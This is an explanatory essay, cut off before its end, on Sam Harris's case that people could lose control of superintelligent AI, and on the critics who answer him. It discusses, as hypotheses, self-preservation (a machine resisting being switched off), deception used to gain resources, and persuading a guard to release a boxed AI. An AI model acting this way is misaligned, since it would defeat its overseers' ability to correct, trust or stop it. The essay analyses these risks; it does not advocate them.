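# Sam Harris on losing control of superintelligent AI

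## Who Sam Harris is and how he came to speak about AI

Sam Harris (born 1967) is an American writer and podcast host with a background in philosophy and neuroscience who first became known as a critic of religion. Since 2015 he has also argued in public that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves and may then be unable to control them. Most of the argument predates his interest in it. The mathematician I. J. Good described runaway self-improvement by machines in 1965, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the problem, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Harris has reduced the case to a few premises that a lay audience can follow, and on his podcast, Making Sense, he has interviewed many of the people who work on the problem.

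He earned a degree in philosophy from Stanford University in 2000 and a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2009. For his doctorate, he used brain scans to study belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Between the two degrees he wrote *The End of Faith* (2004), an attack on religious belief that spent 33 weeks on the New York Times bestseller list. In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), he argues that science can determine human values. He started his podcast in September 2013 under the name Waking Up. Episodes often run longer than two hours, and AI is one of its many subjects, along with meditation, free will, terrorism and American politics.

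Harris is not an AI researcher. He argues about AI from general claims about minds, brains and incentives, and seldom from the details of how engineers train a particular system. That is a fair reason to discount his views on technical questions, such as how soon a given method will work, but it matters less for philosophical ones, such as whether intelligence needs a biological brain. Deferring to specialists also settles little when they disagree, as they did at the meeting where he became seriously interested in AI.

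### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The three founders of the AI company DeepMind sat on its scientific committee, as did Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no media and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. One session covered how and when anyone might create human-level AI. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke at another, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", which covered Good's idea that machines able to improve themselves could rapidly surpass human ability.

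Harris is not among the listed speakers, and the participants' biographies in the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) omit him, but he sits in the front row of the group photograph. This fits the account he gave that April in a podcast episode, *Ask Me Anything #1* (2015), where he spent about sixteen minutes on a listener's question about AI. He said that Musk, a friend, had brought him. Musk had recently called AI perhaps the greatest threat to human survival. Harris had not spent much time on the subject and did not know what to make of the warning, but he thought Musk was too close to the details to dismiss. The show notes of a 2017 interview, This Week in Startups' *Sam Harris on threat of AI, chasm btwn insiders & public*, also trace his interest to "an initial conversation with Elon Musk".

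Harris said the timescale struck him. He was used to hearing in public discussion that nothing very alarming would happen for fifty to a hundred years, but almost nobody in San Juan talked that way. Some people there wanted to slow AI development, while those doing the work most energetically wanted to persuade them that there was no need. He recalled that even the second group conceded that five to ten years might bring rather alarming progress.

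The promise of confidentiality makes this recollection hard to check. The attendees also probably took the prospect of rapid progress more seriously than colleagues who stayed home, since they had chosen to travel to a meeting about the long-term dangers of AI. Still, ChatGPT was released within the window Harris reported, 2020 to 2025. As a forecast of alarming progress, that window has held up better than the fifty to a hundred years he had been hearing elsewhere, though this is a much weaker claim than a forecast of machines that surpass people.

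### The essay, the talk and their vocabulary

Each year on the website Edge, the literary agent John Brockman put one question to scientists and writers, and the question for 2015 was about thinking machines. Harris wrote *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015) in response after he came home from Puerto Rico. In it, he argues that people will probably build machines of superhuman intelligence, and that a handful of people may do so before anyone knows how to keep such a machine obedient. Edge's page for the essay is dated 7 June 2015, but Harris had finished it by 25 April, when he read it aloud on the podcast. He also posted it on his blog, and The Daily Beast republished it.

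In June 2016, Harris gave the talk that made him widely known on the subject, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, at TEDSummit, a conference run by the lecture organisation TED. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) summarised it for the Future of Life Institute on 7 October, when it was newly online. Harris concludes from three assumptions about intelligence and progress that superintelligent machines are coming, and he warns that people are not taking the danger seriously.

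Both works use terms that need defining. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can learn and reason across many fields, as people can. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else does not qualify. In the essay, Harris similarly described general intelligence as the ability to learn new concepts and use them in unfamiliar contexts. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Harris often does not distinguish between the two, and wrote in 2015 of "a superintelligent AGI". An intelligence explosion would be a rapid progression from AGI to superintelligence. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine better at it than its makers could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

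In 2015, Harris usually called the danger the control problem, meaning the problem of keeping a machine more capable than people obedient or correctable. Researchers now more often speak of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to. Solving one would not require solving the other, since people could switch off a perfectly controlled machine that had the wrong goals, and a perfectly aligned machine would act well even if nobody could switch it off. By February 2018, the alignment problem was among the listed topics of Harris's *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

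When Harris made his early statements about AI, in 2015 and 2016, the public did not yet have large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. He therefore had to imagine the machine he was describing. Whether his statements were reasonable at the time is a separate question from how well they apply to the machines companies have built since.

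### Interviewer and populariser

After the talk, Harris did most of his work on AI through interviews. His guests have included Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the historian of technology George Dyson and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik. Russell, Dyson and Gopnik appeared in a single episode of nearly four hours, which Edge's *Possible Minds* (2019) announced. More recently, Harris has discussed the forecast "AI 2027" with Daniel Kokotajlo in *Countdown to Superintelligence* (2025), and the race between AI companies with the technology ethicist Tristan Harris (no relation) in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026).

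Most of the people listed share his worry, though Gopnik is a sceptic. The format also makes it hard to tell who holds which view. A claim that a listener remembers from Making Sense may well be the guest's, or one that Harris assumed only for the sake of a question.

The filmmaker Jay Shapiro turned the archive into a series of audio documentaries, including *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, which combines excerpts from the interviews with his own analysis, critical perspectives and thought experiments (Making Sense, 2022). It came out on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it records how Harris and his guests framed the subject before most people had used an LLM. Harris has also discussed AI on other people's shows, including Joe Rogan's podcast, where he has been a repeated guest. Public radio carried a segment too, which WFDD's *What Happens When Humans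 Develop Super Intelligent AI?* introduced with his view that superhuman AI is a matter of when, not if.

Of Harris's statements about AI, the fourteen-minute TED talk has probably reached the most people. TED's page for it showed 6,197,515 views on 10 May 2024, a little under eight years after he gave it. That figure doesn't measure how many people he persuaded, because one person can watch twice, many leave early, and some of those who stay to the end were already worried. Measuring the talk's effect on opinion would require asking viewers what they believed before and after watching, and comparing them with similar people who never watched.

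### Effective altruism and longtermism

There is better evidence for one small and unusual group, effective altruists, who use evidence and careful reasoning to try to do the most good with their money and careers. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, has been on Harris's podcast several times, most recently in 2026 for an episode on effective altruism, AI and the end of work. Their earlier conversations led many listeners to join Giving What We Can, an organisation MacAskill co-founded, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Harris took the pledge too, and in September 2020 he committed at least 10% of the profits of his meditation app, also called Waking Up, which became the first company to take the organisation's pledge for businesses.

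The research group Rethink Priorities surveys the movement's members and asks where they first heard of it. In the *EA Survey 2020*, 167 people chose "Other" and wrote in an answer; nine of them named Harris and 28 named the philosopher Peter Singer. About 7% of that year's respondents chose the separate category for podcasts, compared with 3% of those who had joined before 2017. A member of the survey team coded the podcasts people named, and Harris's made up 62.6% of them. Of the respondents who came through him, 125 were men and 19 were women. In another tally, of 115 written comments about podcasts, 59% mentioned a Harris podcast and 63% mentioned MacAskill, so both men must share the credit for many of these introductions.

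Together, the figures suggest that Harris was the first contact for a few in every hundred respondents, which is a lot for one broadcaster. But the survey covers only people who joined the movement and chose to respond, leaving out the far larger number who listened and did nothing or were unconvinced. People can also hear of effective altruism without coming to fear AI. Many members give to global health charities or work on animal welfare, and some of those who found the movement through Harris may have cared about AI before they heard him.

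Longtermism, the part of the movement closest to Harris's argument, is the view that people today should give great weight to the interests of people in the far future. MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, have defended it. Ord attended the Puerto Rico conference and has been a guest on Making Sense. Longtermists care especially about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's future, because either would deprive every later generation of a chance at a good future.

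Harris shares the concern but emphasizes a different outcome. In the Future of Life Institute's *Sam Harris on Global Priorities, Existential Risk, and What Matters Most* (2020), an interview from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, he said that people should think about existential risk much more than they do. But he worried less about extinction than about a catastrophe that left survivors in lasting misery, because killing everyone is much harder than killing billions and ruining life for the rest. That reasoning is strong for his examples, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but less obviously right for a hostile superintelligence, which might be able to kill everyone.

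He also thought the prospect of misery moves people more. He noted that many people cannot say what would be wrong with everyone dying painlessly in their sleep, since nobody would be left to suffer or mourn. When the interviewer, Lucas Perry, opened by asking for the world's most important problems, Harris began with people's failure to agree on basic facts through honest conversation, which he called "value alignment, not with superintelligent AI, but with other human beings".

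His ties to the movement were strained in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist and a leading example of "earning to give", which means seeking a high income in order to donate it. Harris had interviewed him admiringly about this in December 2021. In a short episode after the collapse, Harris said that he had not expected wrongdoing of this kind and that he could detect no deceit even when he listened to the interview again. He added that he had always kept some distance from the effective altruist community, which seemed to him like a cult, but he defended its principles.

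He discussed the collapse again with MacAskill on 1 April 2024, in *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*. According to a listener's timestamped recap, posted under AnonymousTurtle's *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (2024), Harris said the collapse had not lowered his opinion of the movement's principles, and compared people who rejected them because of Bankman-Fried to someone who gives up vegetarianism because Hitler was a vegetarian.

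## Why he thinks superintelligence will be built

Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, told anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming to find something wrong with one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Human intelligence is probably nowhere near the highest level possible.

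Harris thinks people will build superintelligent AI. If intelligence is information processing, a machine can in principle do whatever a brain does. If people keep improving their machines, they will eventually build one that does. And if human intelligence is nowhere near the peak, machines will go on to surpass it. The only alternative he could see was a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid strike, bad enough to halt technical progress for good.

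He later shortened the argument. In August 2023 he told the interviewer Steven Bartlett, in The Diary Of CEO's *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, that it needs only two assumptions. These are that progress continues and that intelligence is substrate independent, meaning it depends on how a system processes information and not on what the system is made of. He raised the possibility of intelligence above the human level only when discussing how far such machines might go.

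Harris also said that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress at all is enough. He was not relying on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Slow progress is eventually enough if each year's gain is about as large as the last, but gains can shrink. A machine that improves by half a unit, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, keeps improving forever but never gains more than one unit in total. If human ability is two units away, the machine never reaches it. So Harris must also assume that gains don't shrink this fast, or that researchers find a new method when gains from the old one dwindle.

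He also didn't account for cost in the talk. He told Bartlett that every increment of intelligence is valuable, so even a 3% improvement pays for itself. That is a good reason to expect companies to fund the next improvement while each one costs little compared with what it earns, but a weaker one if each costs ten times as much as the last.

Harris did not say how or when superintelligence would be built. His argument therefore doesn't depend on any one technique working. But the lack of a date means that no run of disappointing years could refute it, and that it offers little help to someone deciding what to do this decade.

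### Whether a machine can do what a brain does

Harris's evidence for the first assumption is that machines already beat people at narrow tasks, and that brains, which consist only of atoms, have general intelligence. Calculators show that arithmetic doesn't need a brain, and brains show that some arrangement of matter can think flexibly, but this evidence doesn't quite show that silicon can. For that, Harris also needs the brain's intelligence to come from a kind of processing that a computer could carry out.

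In *The Multiverse & You (& You & You & You…)*, Harris (2016) discussed the possibility of superintelligence with Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. Tegmark thought that some people dismiss the idea of machines smarter than humans for mystical reasons, because they believe there is more to a person than particles and information processing. He argued that if there isn't, no law of physics forbids something more intelligent. Unlike a brain, a computer also doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

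The physicist Roger Penrose rejects this assumption on scientific grounds, because he thinks the brain uses quantum effects in ways that no ordinary computer could reproduce, though few of his colleagues agree. Some philosophers object that a simulation is not the real thing, since a simulated storm makes nobody wet. This is a serious objection to the claim that machines could be conscious, but a weak one to the claim that they could be intelligent, because a simulated calculation still gives the correct sum. Harris has said throughout that his machine might not be conscious. The assumption therefore looks sound, but it establishes only that a thinking machine is possible, and there are many physically possible things that nobody has managed to build.

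### Whether people will keep improving their machines

Harris expects people to keep improving AI because intelligence is either the source of everything they value or the means of protecting it. They want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer, understand economies and improve climate science.

In October 2016, soon after the TED talk appeared online, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued against the idea that all this must end in superintelligence. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb, criticizes Bostrom's book rather than Harris. Cegłowski agreed that minds arise from ordinary physics and that nobody has a reason in advance to think human intelligence is near the limit. But he doubted the proposed route to superintelligence. AI was succeeding, he said, because companies trained fairly simple neural networks, which are programs that learn from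 examples, on enormous amounts of data, not because programs redesigned themselves. An engineer can't keep improving a trained network by adjusting some part of it, short of retraining it on more data. That kind of progress might stall when the data ran out.

Cegłowski also doubted that a machine would want to improve itself. His example was a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. This objection weakens Bostrom's argument more than Harris's. In Harris's argument, people improve the machines until they reach human level, and a company that built a brilliant machine with no ambition would presumably change the training and try again.

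The larger gap in Harris's case is that he lists only disasters as things that could stop progress. Governments could also decide to stop, as many have with human reproductive cloning. Harris gave a reason to doubt this in his 2015 essay. He wrote that the most dangerous innovations in synthetic biology, such as changes to inherited genes, are not the most tempting ones, but that the most powerful methods in AI are also the riskiest. In *More From Sam*, Harris (2025) said that he wasn't talking about stopping AI development, which he did not think would happen under any regime. This is a judgement about politics, and it could be wrong even if he is right about everything else, for instance if enough people came to believe his warning.

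Cegłowski also thought the believers themselves were a reason for doubt. If people in robes come to the door with an unanswerable case that a UFO is on its way, he argued, it is sensible to take the robes into account. He thought believers in superintelligence looked similar from outside, with their talk of immortality and of a godlike being. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, replies that the psychology of believers reveals little about the world. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. MIRI has an obvious stake in the matter, but the point is a good one. Strange supporters are a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it shouldn't be dismissed without being checked.

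### Whether there is much room above human intelligence

In the TED talk, Harris placed a chicken, ordinary people and the mathematician John von Neumann on a single spectrum of intelligence, and said that the spectrum very likely extends much further than anyone now imagines.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, denies that such a spectrum exists. In a 2017 essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", he argued that intelligence is a bundle of abilities which people, animals and machines have in different mixtures, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which few people could do. Cegłowski had made a related complaint that, without a definition of intelligence, nobody knows whether it is a quantity that anyone can maximise. He said human intelligence might be a trade-off, in which having more of one ability means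 having less of another.

Harris's argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. In 2015 he predicted a machine that beats people at every task, and such a machine would be ahead however anyone weighs the tasks. An ordinary computer already has superhuman memory and calculating ability, so any AGI would start with these unless its makers took extraordinary steps to limit it. He went further when he told Bartlett that human-level AGI will never exist, not even for fifteen minutes, because nobody would bother to make its calculator worse. Kelly's objection still counts against the claim about every task. A machine could be far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others for a long time, and it might lag at the ones it would need to manage without people.

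David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a past guest on Harris's podcast, raises a deeper objection. He accepts that thinking machines are possible, but he holds that people are already "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood if they have enough time and memory. The idea resembles the result in computer science that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and storage. If Deutsch is right, people crossed a threshold that chickens did not, and there is no further threshold to cross, so a machine could outdo people only in speed and memory.

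This objection weakens Harris's case less than it might seem to, because he claims that speed alone would be enough. Deutsch's position also implies that people could use the same hardware to increase their own speed and memory. Harris responded to a similar proposal, that people should join their brains to the machines, by arguing that building a superintelligence is probably easier than building one and also completing the neuroscience needed to connect it to a brain. In a race, the machine would therefore probably come first. The dispute then depends largely on how much advantage speed gives.

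### What a million-fold speed would be worth

Harris imagines a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he says, so the machine should think a million times faster than its builders. In one week it would do a million weeks of work. Divided by the 52 weeks in a year, that is about 19,200 years, which he rounds to 20,000. By the same arithmetic, a competitor with a six-month lead would be 500,000 years ahead. (When he retold the story to Bartlett, with ten smart people in a room, he gave 20,000 years for every *two* weeks. At a million-fold speed it would be about 38,000.)

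The million-fold figure compares the speed of components, which is a poor guide to the speed of thought because a single thought may take a vast number of operations. Today's LLMs write perhaps tens of times faster than a person speaks. Companies can also run many copies at once. A thousand copies working for a week put in about 19 years of labour, but they can't do what one researcher does in 19 years if each step depends on the one before.

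Most work also takes more than thought. In the Idle Words talk, Cegłowski pointed out that a machine that is learning about the world has to watch events that take seconds or longer and deal with people at human speed. Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip on a desert island, because their skill depends on what a civilisation supplies.

Suppose a project spends a share *w* of its time waiting for experiments, data or hardware, and the rest on thinking. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times faster, a formula computer engineers call Amdahl's law. With *s* at a million, the project runs about ten times faster if *w* is 10%, and about a hundred times faster if *w* is 1%. Harris's six-month lead then amounts to five or fifty years of work, rather than 500,000.

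Fifty years is still an enormous lead, roughly the gap between the first personal computers and the machines of 2026. The share of time spent waiting isn't fixed, either. A fast-thinking machine could design better experiments, run many at once or replace some with simulations. Cegłowski's idea that a machine would need a long childhood among people looks less plausible now, because LLMs learned most of what they know from recorded text within months. Copying helps too, since copies can share what they learn at once, as Harris told Bartlett. His figures are best read as an upper limit that only work done entirely by thinking could approach.

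### How soon, and whether it matters

The reassurance Harris heard most often was that superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away. In his TED talk, he said one researcher had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark attributed this comparison to the AI researcher Andrew Ng and acknowledged that Ng's camp might be right about the timescale. He also noted that the people who say not to worry contradict one another. Some think machines won't match people for centuries, while others expect machines to do so within their lifetimes and are sure it will go well.

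Harris called it a non sequitur to dismiss the risk because superintelligence may be decades away. He argued that people need to learn how to build such a machine safely before they build it, and that nobody knows how long that will take. If it takes sixty years, fifty years' notice is too little. He borrowed Russell's analogy that if aliens sent a message saying they would arrive in fifty years, nobody would spend the time relaxing.

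This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a distant date settles the matter. It doesn't show that work done decades ahead would help, and such work may not help much if nobody knows what the machine will be like. Cegłowski compared the present understanding of minds to alchemy. MIRI answered that people lose very little by starting early if the problem is easy, and lose a lot by starting late if it is hard. That seems right as long as early work takes little attention away from other problems, but Cegłowski complained that it distracts the industry from harms that machine learning already causes.

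In January 2017 Harris joined Musk, Bostrom, Russell and five others on a panel at the Future of Life Institute's Beneficial AI conference in Asilomar, California. Tegmark, who chaired the panel, asked whether superintelligence was possible, and all nine said it was. The institute had chosen the panelists, so their agreement doesn't show what experts in general thought, but one of them was Demis Hassabis, whose company, DeepMind, was trying to build AGI.

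ChatGPT changed how Harris thought superintelligent AI would arrive. He told Bartlett that people who thought about AI safety had always expected the laboratories to grow more cautious as they got closer. They pictured a powerful system in a sealed room, cut off from the internet, and a tense decision about whether to connect it. Instead, companies built their systems in the open, with millions of users and other businesses already depending on them. Harris said he couldn't remember Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Russell expecting this, but would have to check. His sense of what was urgent also changed, and he now worried that people's misuse of existing AI could make life unlivable before AGI came.

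In March 2023, Harris talked to Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about ChatGPT, the weaknesses of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and the prospects of slowing progress (Harris, 2023, *The Trouble with AI*). Marcus has argued for years that deep learning picks up patterns without a reliable grasp of what they mean, and that AGI will need other methods as well. If he is right, AGI might be further off than LLMs make it seem. That would not affect Harris's argument, because he never said which method would work.

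Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied the date and method that Harris had left out. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted the rise of chatbots and training runs costing $100 million. In "AI 2027", the scenario he and his co-authors published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence around the end of that year. Harris interviewed him about it that June. A forecast this specific could be wrong even if the general argument is right.

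Early in 2026 Harris heard the opposite view on his podcast from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation. The episode's description lists "why LLMs won't spawn AGI" as a topic. Pearl has long argued that observing which things occur together isn't enough for a system to work out what would happen if someone intervened, or what would have happened if circumstances had been different. An LLM can repeat causal knowledge that people have written down, but he considers this different from working it out.

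Even Harris has found it hard to stay alarmed about AI. When his co-host said on 30 December 2025 that he had become less scared, Harris replied that concern is hard to sustain even for someone who has found no good argument against it. He had opened the TED talk with the same observation nearly ten years before.

### The evidence of late 2026

METR, an independent group that measures AI capabilities, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes on half its attempts. It calls this the model's time horizon. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reports that by 20 November 2026 public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year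 at that rate would multiply it by ten, to nearly seven working weeks. Gains might still dwindle before machines surpass people in all areas, but these figures show no sign of that and make "hundreds of years" very hard to defend.

AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is no longer plausible that such systems only rearrange what people have already written. They still fail on most problems, however. OpenAI's October release contained solutions or progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had tried, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

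Harris's speed argument should also work best for proofs, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answer. But they are weak evidence of how fast a machine could do work that has to wait for events in the physical world. AI research is a better test, since it needs both ideas and large experiments on scarce chips. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This counts against Cegłowski's claim that a trained network can be improved only by adding data, since AI systems now help to improve their successors by doing the programming and research, much as human engineers would. But a factor of two is far from a million. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October,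 although by the end of November its chief executive was calling AI's help a major factor in recent gains. Hardware also remains a limit. The International Energy Agency found that shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were holding back new data centres.

Kelly's description of AI as an uneven mixture of abilities still fits present machines. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR finds that AI is also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the machines may be uneven and still be getting better at nearly everything. Pearl's doubt is harder to test this way. A proof follows from its axioms whatever happens in the world, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis reveals little about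 whether a machine can discover what causes what.

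## Why he thinks people could lose control of it

Harris's second argument is about what happens once such a machine exists. In the TED talk, he said the danger is more likely to come from machines so much more competent than people "that the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us" than from the armies of malicious robots seen in films. He argues that when goals conflict, the more capable side gets its way, whether or not it bears the other ill will.

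"Slightest" is probably too strong a word for the divergence between a machine's goals and ours that Harris fears. Suppose a machine divides the world's resources between food and forests, which people value equally, and the value of each grows with the logarithm of the amount, so that every extra unit matters less than the one before. The best division is half and half. A machine that weights food at 60% and forests at 40% will leave the forests 40% of the resources, which is a loss but no catastrophe, while a machine whose goal omits forests will leave them nothing. Stuart Russell has argued more generally that a machine maximising something that depends on only a few features of the world will often push the other features to extremes, because nothing in its goal holds them back. An omission can look slight to the person who wrote the goal, so Harris's claim is fair if he means that kind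 of divergence.

### People and ants

Harris used ants to illustrate the danger of indifference. People don't hate ants, and sometimes step over them on the pavement, but destroy them without a qualm when putting up a building. A machine might one day treat people with similar disregard.

The ant analogy is a good answer to the view that harm requires hatred, but it is weaker as a forecast of extinction. An estimated 20 quadrillion ants are alive, because people destroy the nests in their way and ignore the rest. By the same reasoning, people might lose any say over their future and still survive, unless the machine had a use for the whole planet.

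Ants also didn't design people, whereas AI companies choose what a model learns from, test it and can discard it if they dislike the result. If ants had bred people for thousands of generations and kept only those that were kind to ants, people might take more care to avoid harming ants when they build.

Harris had a partial answer to this by the time he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2018. In MIRI's full transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, he credits the idea to Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague. Natural selection favoured people only for passing on their genes, yet it produced people who care about mathematics, music and fiction, and who (to add an obvious case) use contraception. So a process that selects for one goal can produce a mind with different ones. But natural selection has no foresight, whereas engineers can look for unwanted goals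 and train against them. A large part of the dispute is about how well they can do this.

Some people hope to avoid the problem by joining the machines to human brains, so that the machines would share human values as extensions of human beings. Harris expected a stand-alone machine to come first, and he replied that people usually want a technology's safety problems worked out before they put it inside their heads. A merger also wouldn't settle whose values would prevail, since people already disagree about a great deal.

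### Clever machines with pointless goals

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Many people find it hard to believe that something brilliant could want something stupid. Yudkowsky's standard example is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He told Harris he meant that engineers might try to give a machine a good goal, fail for technical reasons, and end up with a goal that is worthless from any point of view. He didn't mean a factory robot that takes its orders too literally, since he thought nobody at Google would be dumb enough to tell a powerful AI to make paperclips.

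To show that such a machine could be competent, Yudkowsky imagined a being from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would become very good at making paperclips, and they would still grow food, do research and defend themselves, because all of that would help them make more. A machine that valued paperclips for their own sake could follow the same plans.

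This is a convincing argument that such a mind is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. To show that it's likely, Harris argued that more of the possible superintelligent machines would be unsafe than safe, so the unsafe kind is easier to build. But engineers don't choose designs at random. Most arrangements of metal can't fly, yet passengers have good reason to trust aeroplanes. The proportion of unsafe designs matters only to the extent that engineers can't control which kind they build, and Yudkowsky's case rests on the claim that they can't.

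Instrumental convergence, the other half of the theory, is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that keeps the stars burning would both need energy. Harris's example was a machine told to cure Alzheimer's disease, which it can't do if somebody turns it off. Russell's version is that you can't bring the coffee if you're dead. Deception can be useful in the same way. Yudkowsky compared the machine to a conman who wants the money and takes no pleasure in the false beliefs themselves. A machine that understood people would know that they give more resources to a system they think is nice.

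The claim is easiest to accept for a machine that plans far ahead and has an open-ended goal. A machine whose only goal was to finish one short task would gain little from seizing a power station, and its makers might be able to train it to accept being switched off. Harris and Yudkowsky both allow for this, but they think a machine won't accept being switched off unless somebody builds that in.

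Harris also raised the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's earlier reply on the podcast that he would unplug the machine or shoot it. Yudkowsky answered that a machine smarter than Tyson would not give him a reason to. He described two text chats in which he had played an AI locked in a box and talked the other player into letting him out, for stakes of $10 and $20. What was said remains secret, which makes these games poor evidence, and Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 blog post that he had lost two of three later games at higher stakes. Still, he is not a superintelligence, and a guard whom a person can sometimes persuade would be weak protection against one.

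### If there are moral truths, why wouldn't it find them?

This poses a puzzle for Harris in particular, because in *The Moral Landscape* he defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He holds that moral truths are facts about the wellbeing of conscious creatures, and that science can discover them. A superintelligence ought to be better at science than anyone, so why would it not discover what is good and then do it?

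Harris admitted to Yudkowsky that he has some sympathy with this thought. He suspects that intelligence and goodness converge on certain subjects, including human wellbeing, but says that in general they "can be kept apart for a very long time".

Harris and Yudkowsky then discussed David Hume's observation that no statement about what is the case implies what anyone ought to do. The fact that it is cloudy doesn't imply that you should stay indoors, unless you already accept that you should stay in when it is cloudy. Harris thinks the distinction is "ultimately specious", because he takes every real moral question to be a question about what happens to conscious minds. Yudkowsky's reply didn't depend on refuting this. He said a paperclip machine needs to work out only two matters of fact, which are how many paperclips a given plan will produce and which plan will produce the most. If it keeps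 doing this and acts on the results, it never has to work out what it ought to do.

Harris answered that people work in the same way, and that their "oughts" are really complicated questions of fact. Yudkowsky granted that this might be so, but said that people care about the answers because of how they are built. Harris agreed with him that facts about suffering can move a person to act, while the paperclip machine responds only to facts about paperclips.

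On this view, which philosophers call externalism about moral motivation, someone can know that an act is wrong and be wholly unmoved. It removes the contradiction, since Harris can hold that moral truths exist and that a superintelligence might know all of them and ignore them. But it also means that if the machine makes no mistake of fact or logic, Harris can call its actions terrible but not irrational, and the existence of moral truths doesn't protect people from it. Anyone who thinks that truly understanding a moral reason means being moved by it has grounds to be less afraid than Harris is.

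Even a superintelligence that obeyed moral truth, as Harris understands it, might decide to replace humanity. In his ethics, the wellbeing of every conscious creature counts, and in a note to *The Moral Landscape* he accepts that it would be right to sacrifice humanity for beings capable of vastly greater happiness.

### Whether it would be conscious

In the TED talk, Harris said that machines, "whether they're conscious or not", might disregard people. The danger depends on what a machine does. A chess program, for example, can beat its opponent without experiencing anything, as far as anyone can tell.

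He does expect conscious machines eventually. He told Yudkowsky that anyone who denies they are possible has to claim either that consciousness doesn't arise from anything atoms do or that the atoms must be in living tissue, and he found neither claim very plausible. His argument is incomplete because it also requires consciousness to come from information processing, and whether it does is among the least settled questions in science.

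If he is right, a separate moral problem is that people could create minds that suffer, perhaps without knowing it. Yudkowsky thought the most likely way to do this by accident was to build a machine that predicts people by running very accurate models of them, since the models might be conscious too. Consciousness could also make control harder, because people might hesitate to switch off a machine they believed could suffer, even if it only seemed conscious.

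### From Russell to "everyone dies"

People who share Harris's worry disagree about how hard the problem is. By the time Harris interviewed him in November 2016, Russell had begun to treat loss of control as a design fault that might be fixed. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and if the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell proposed machines that are unsure what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it.

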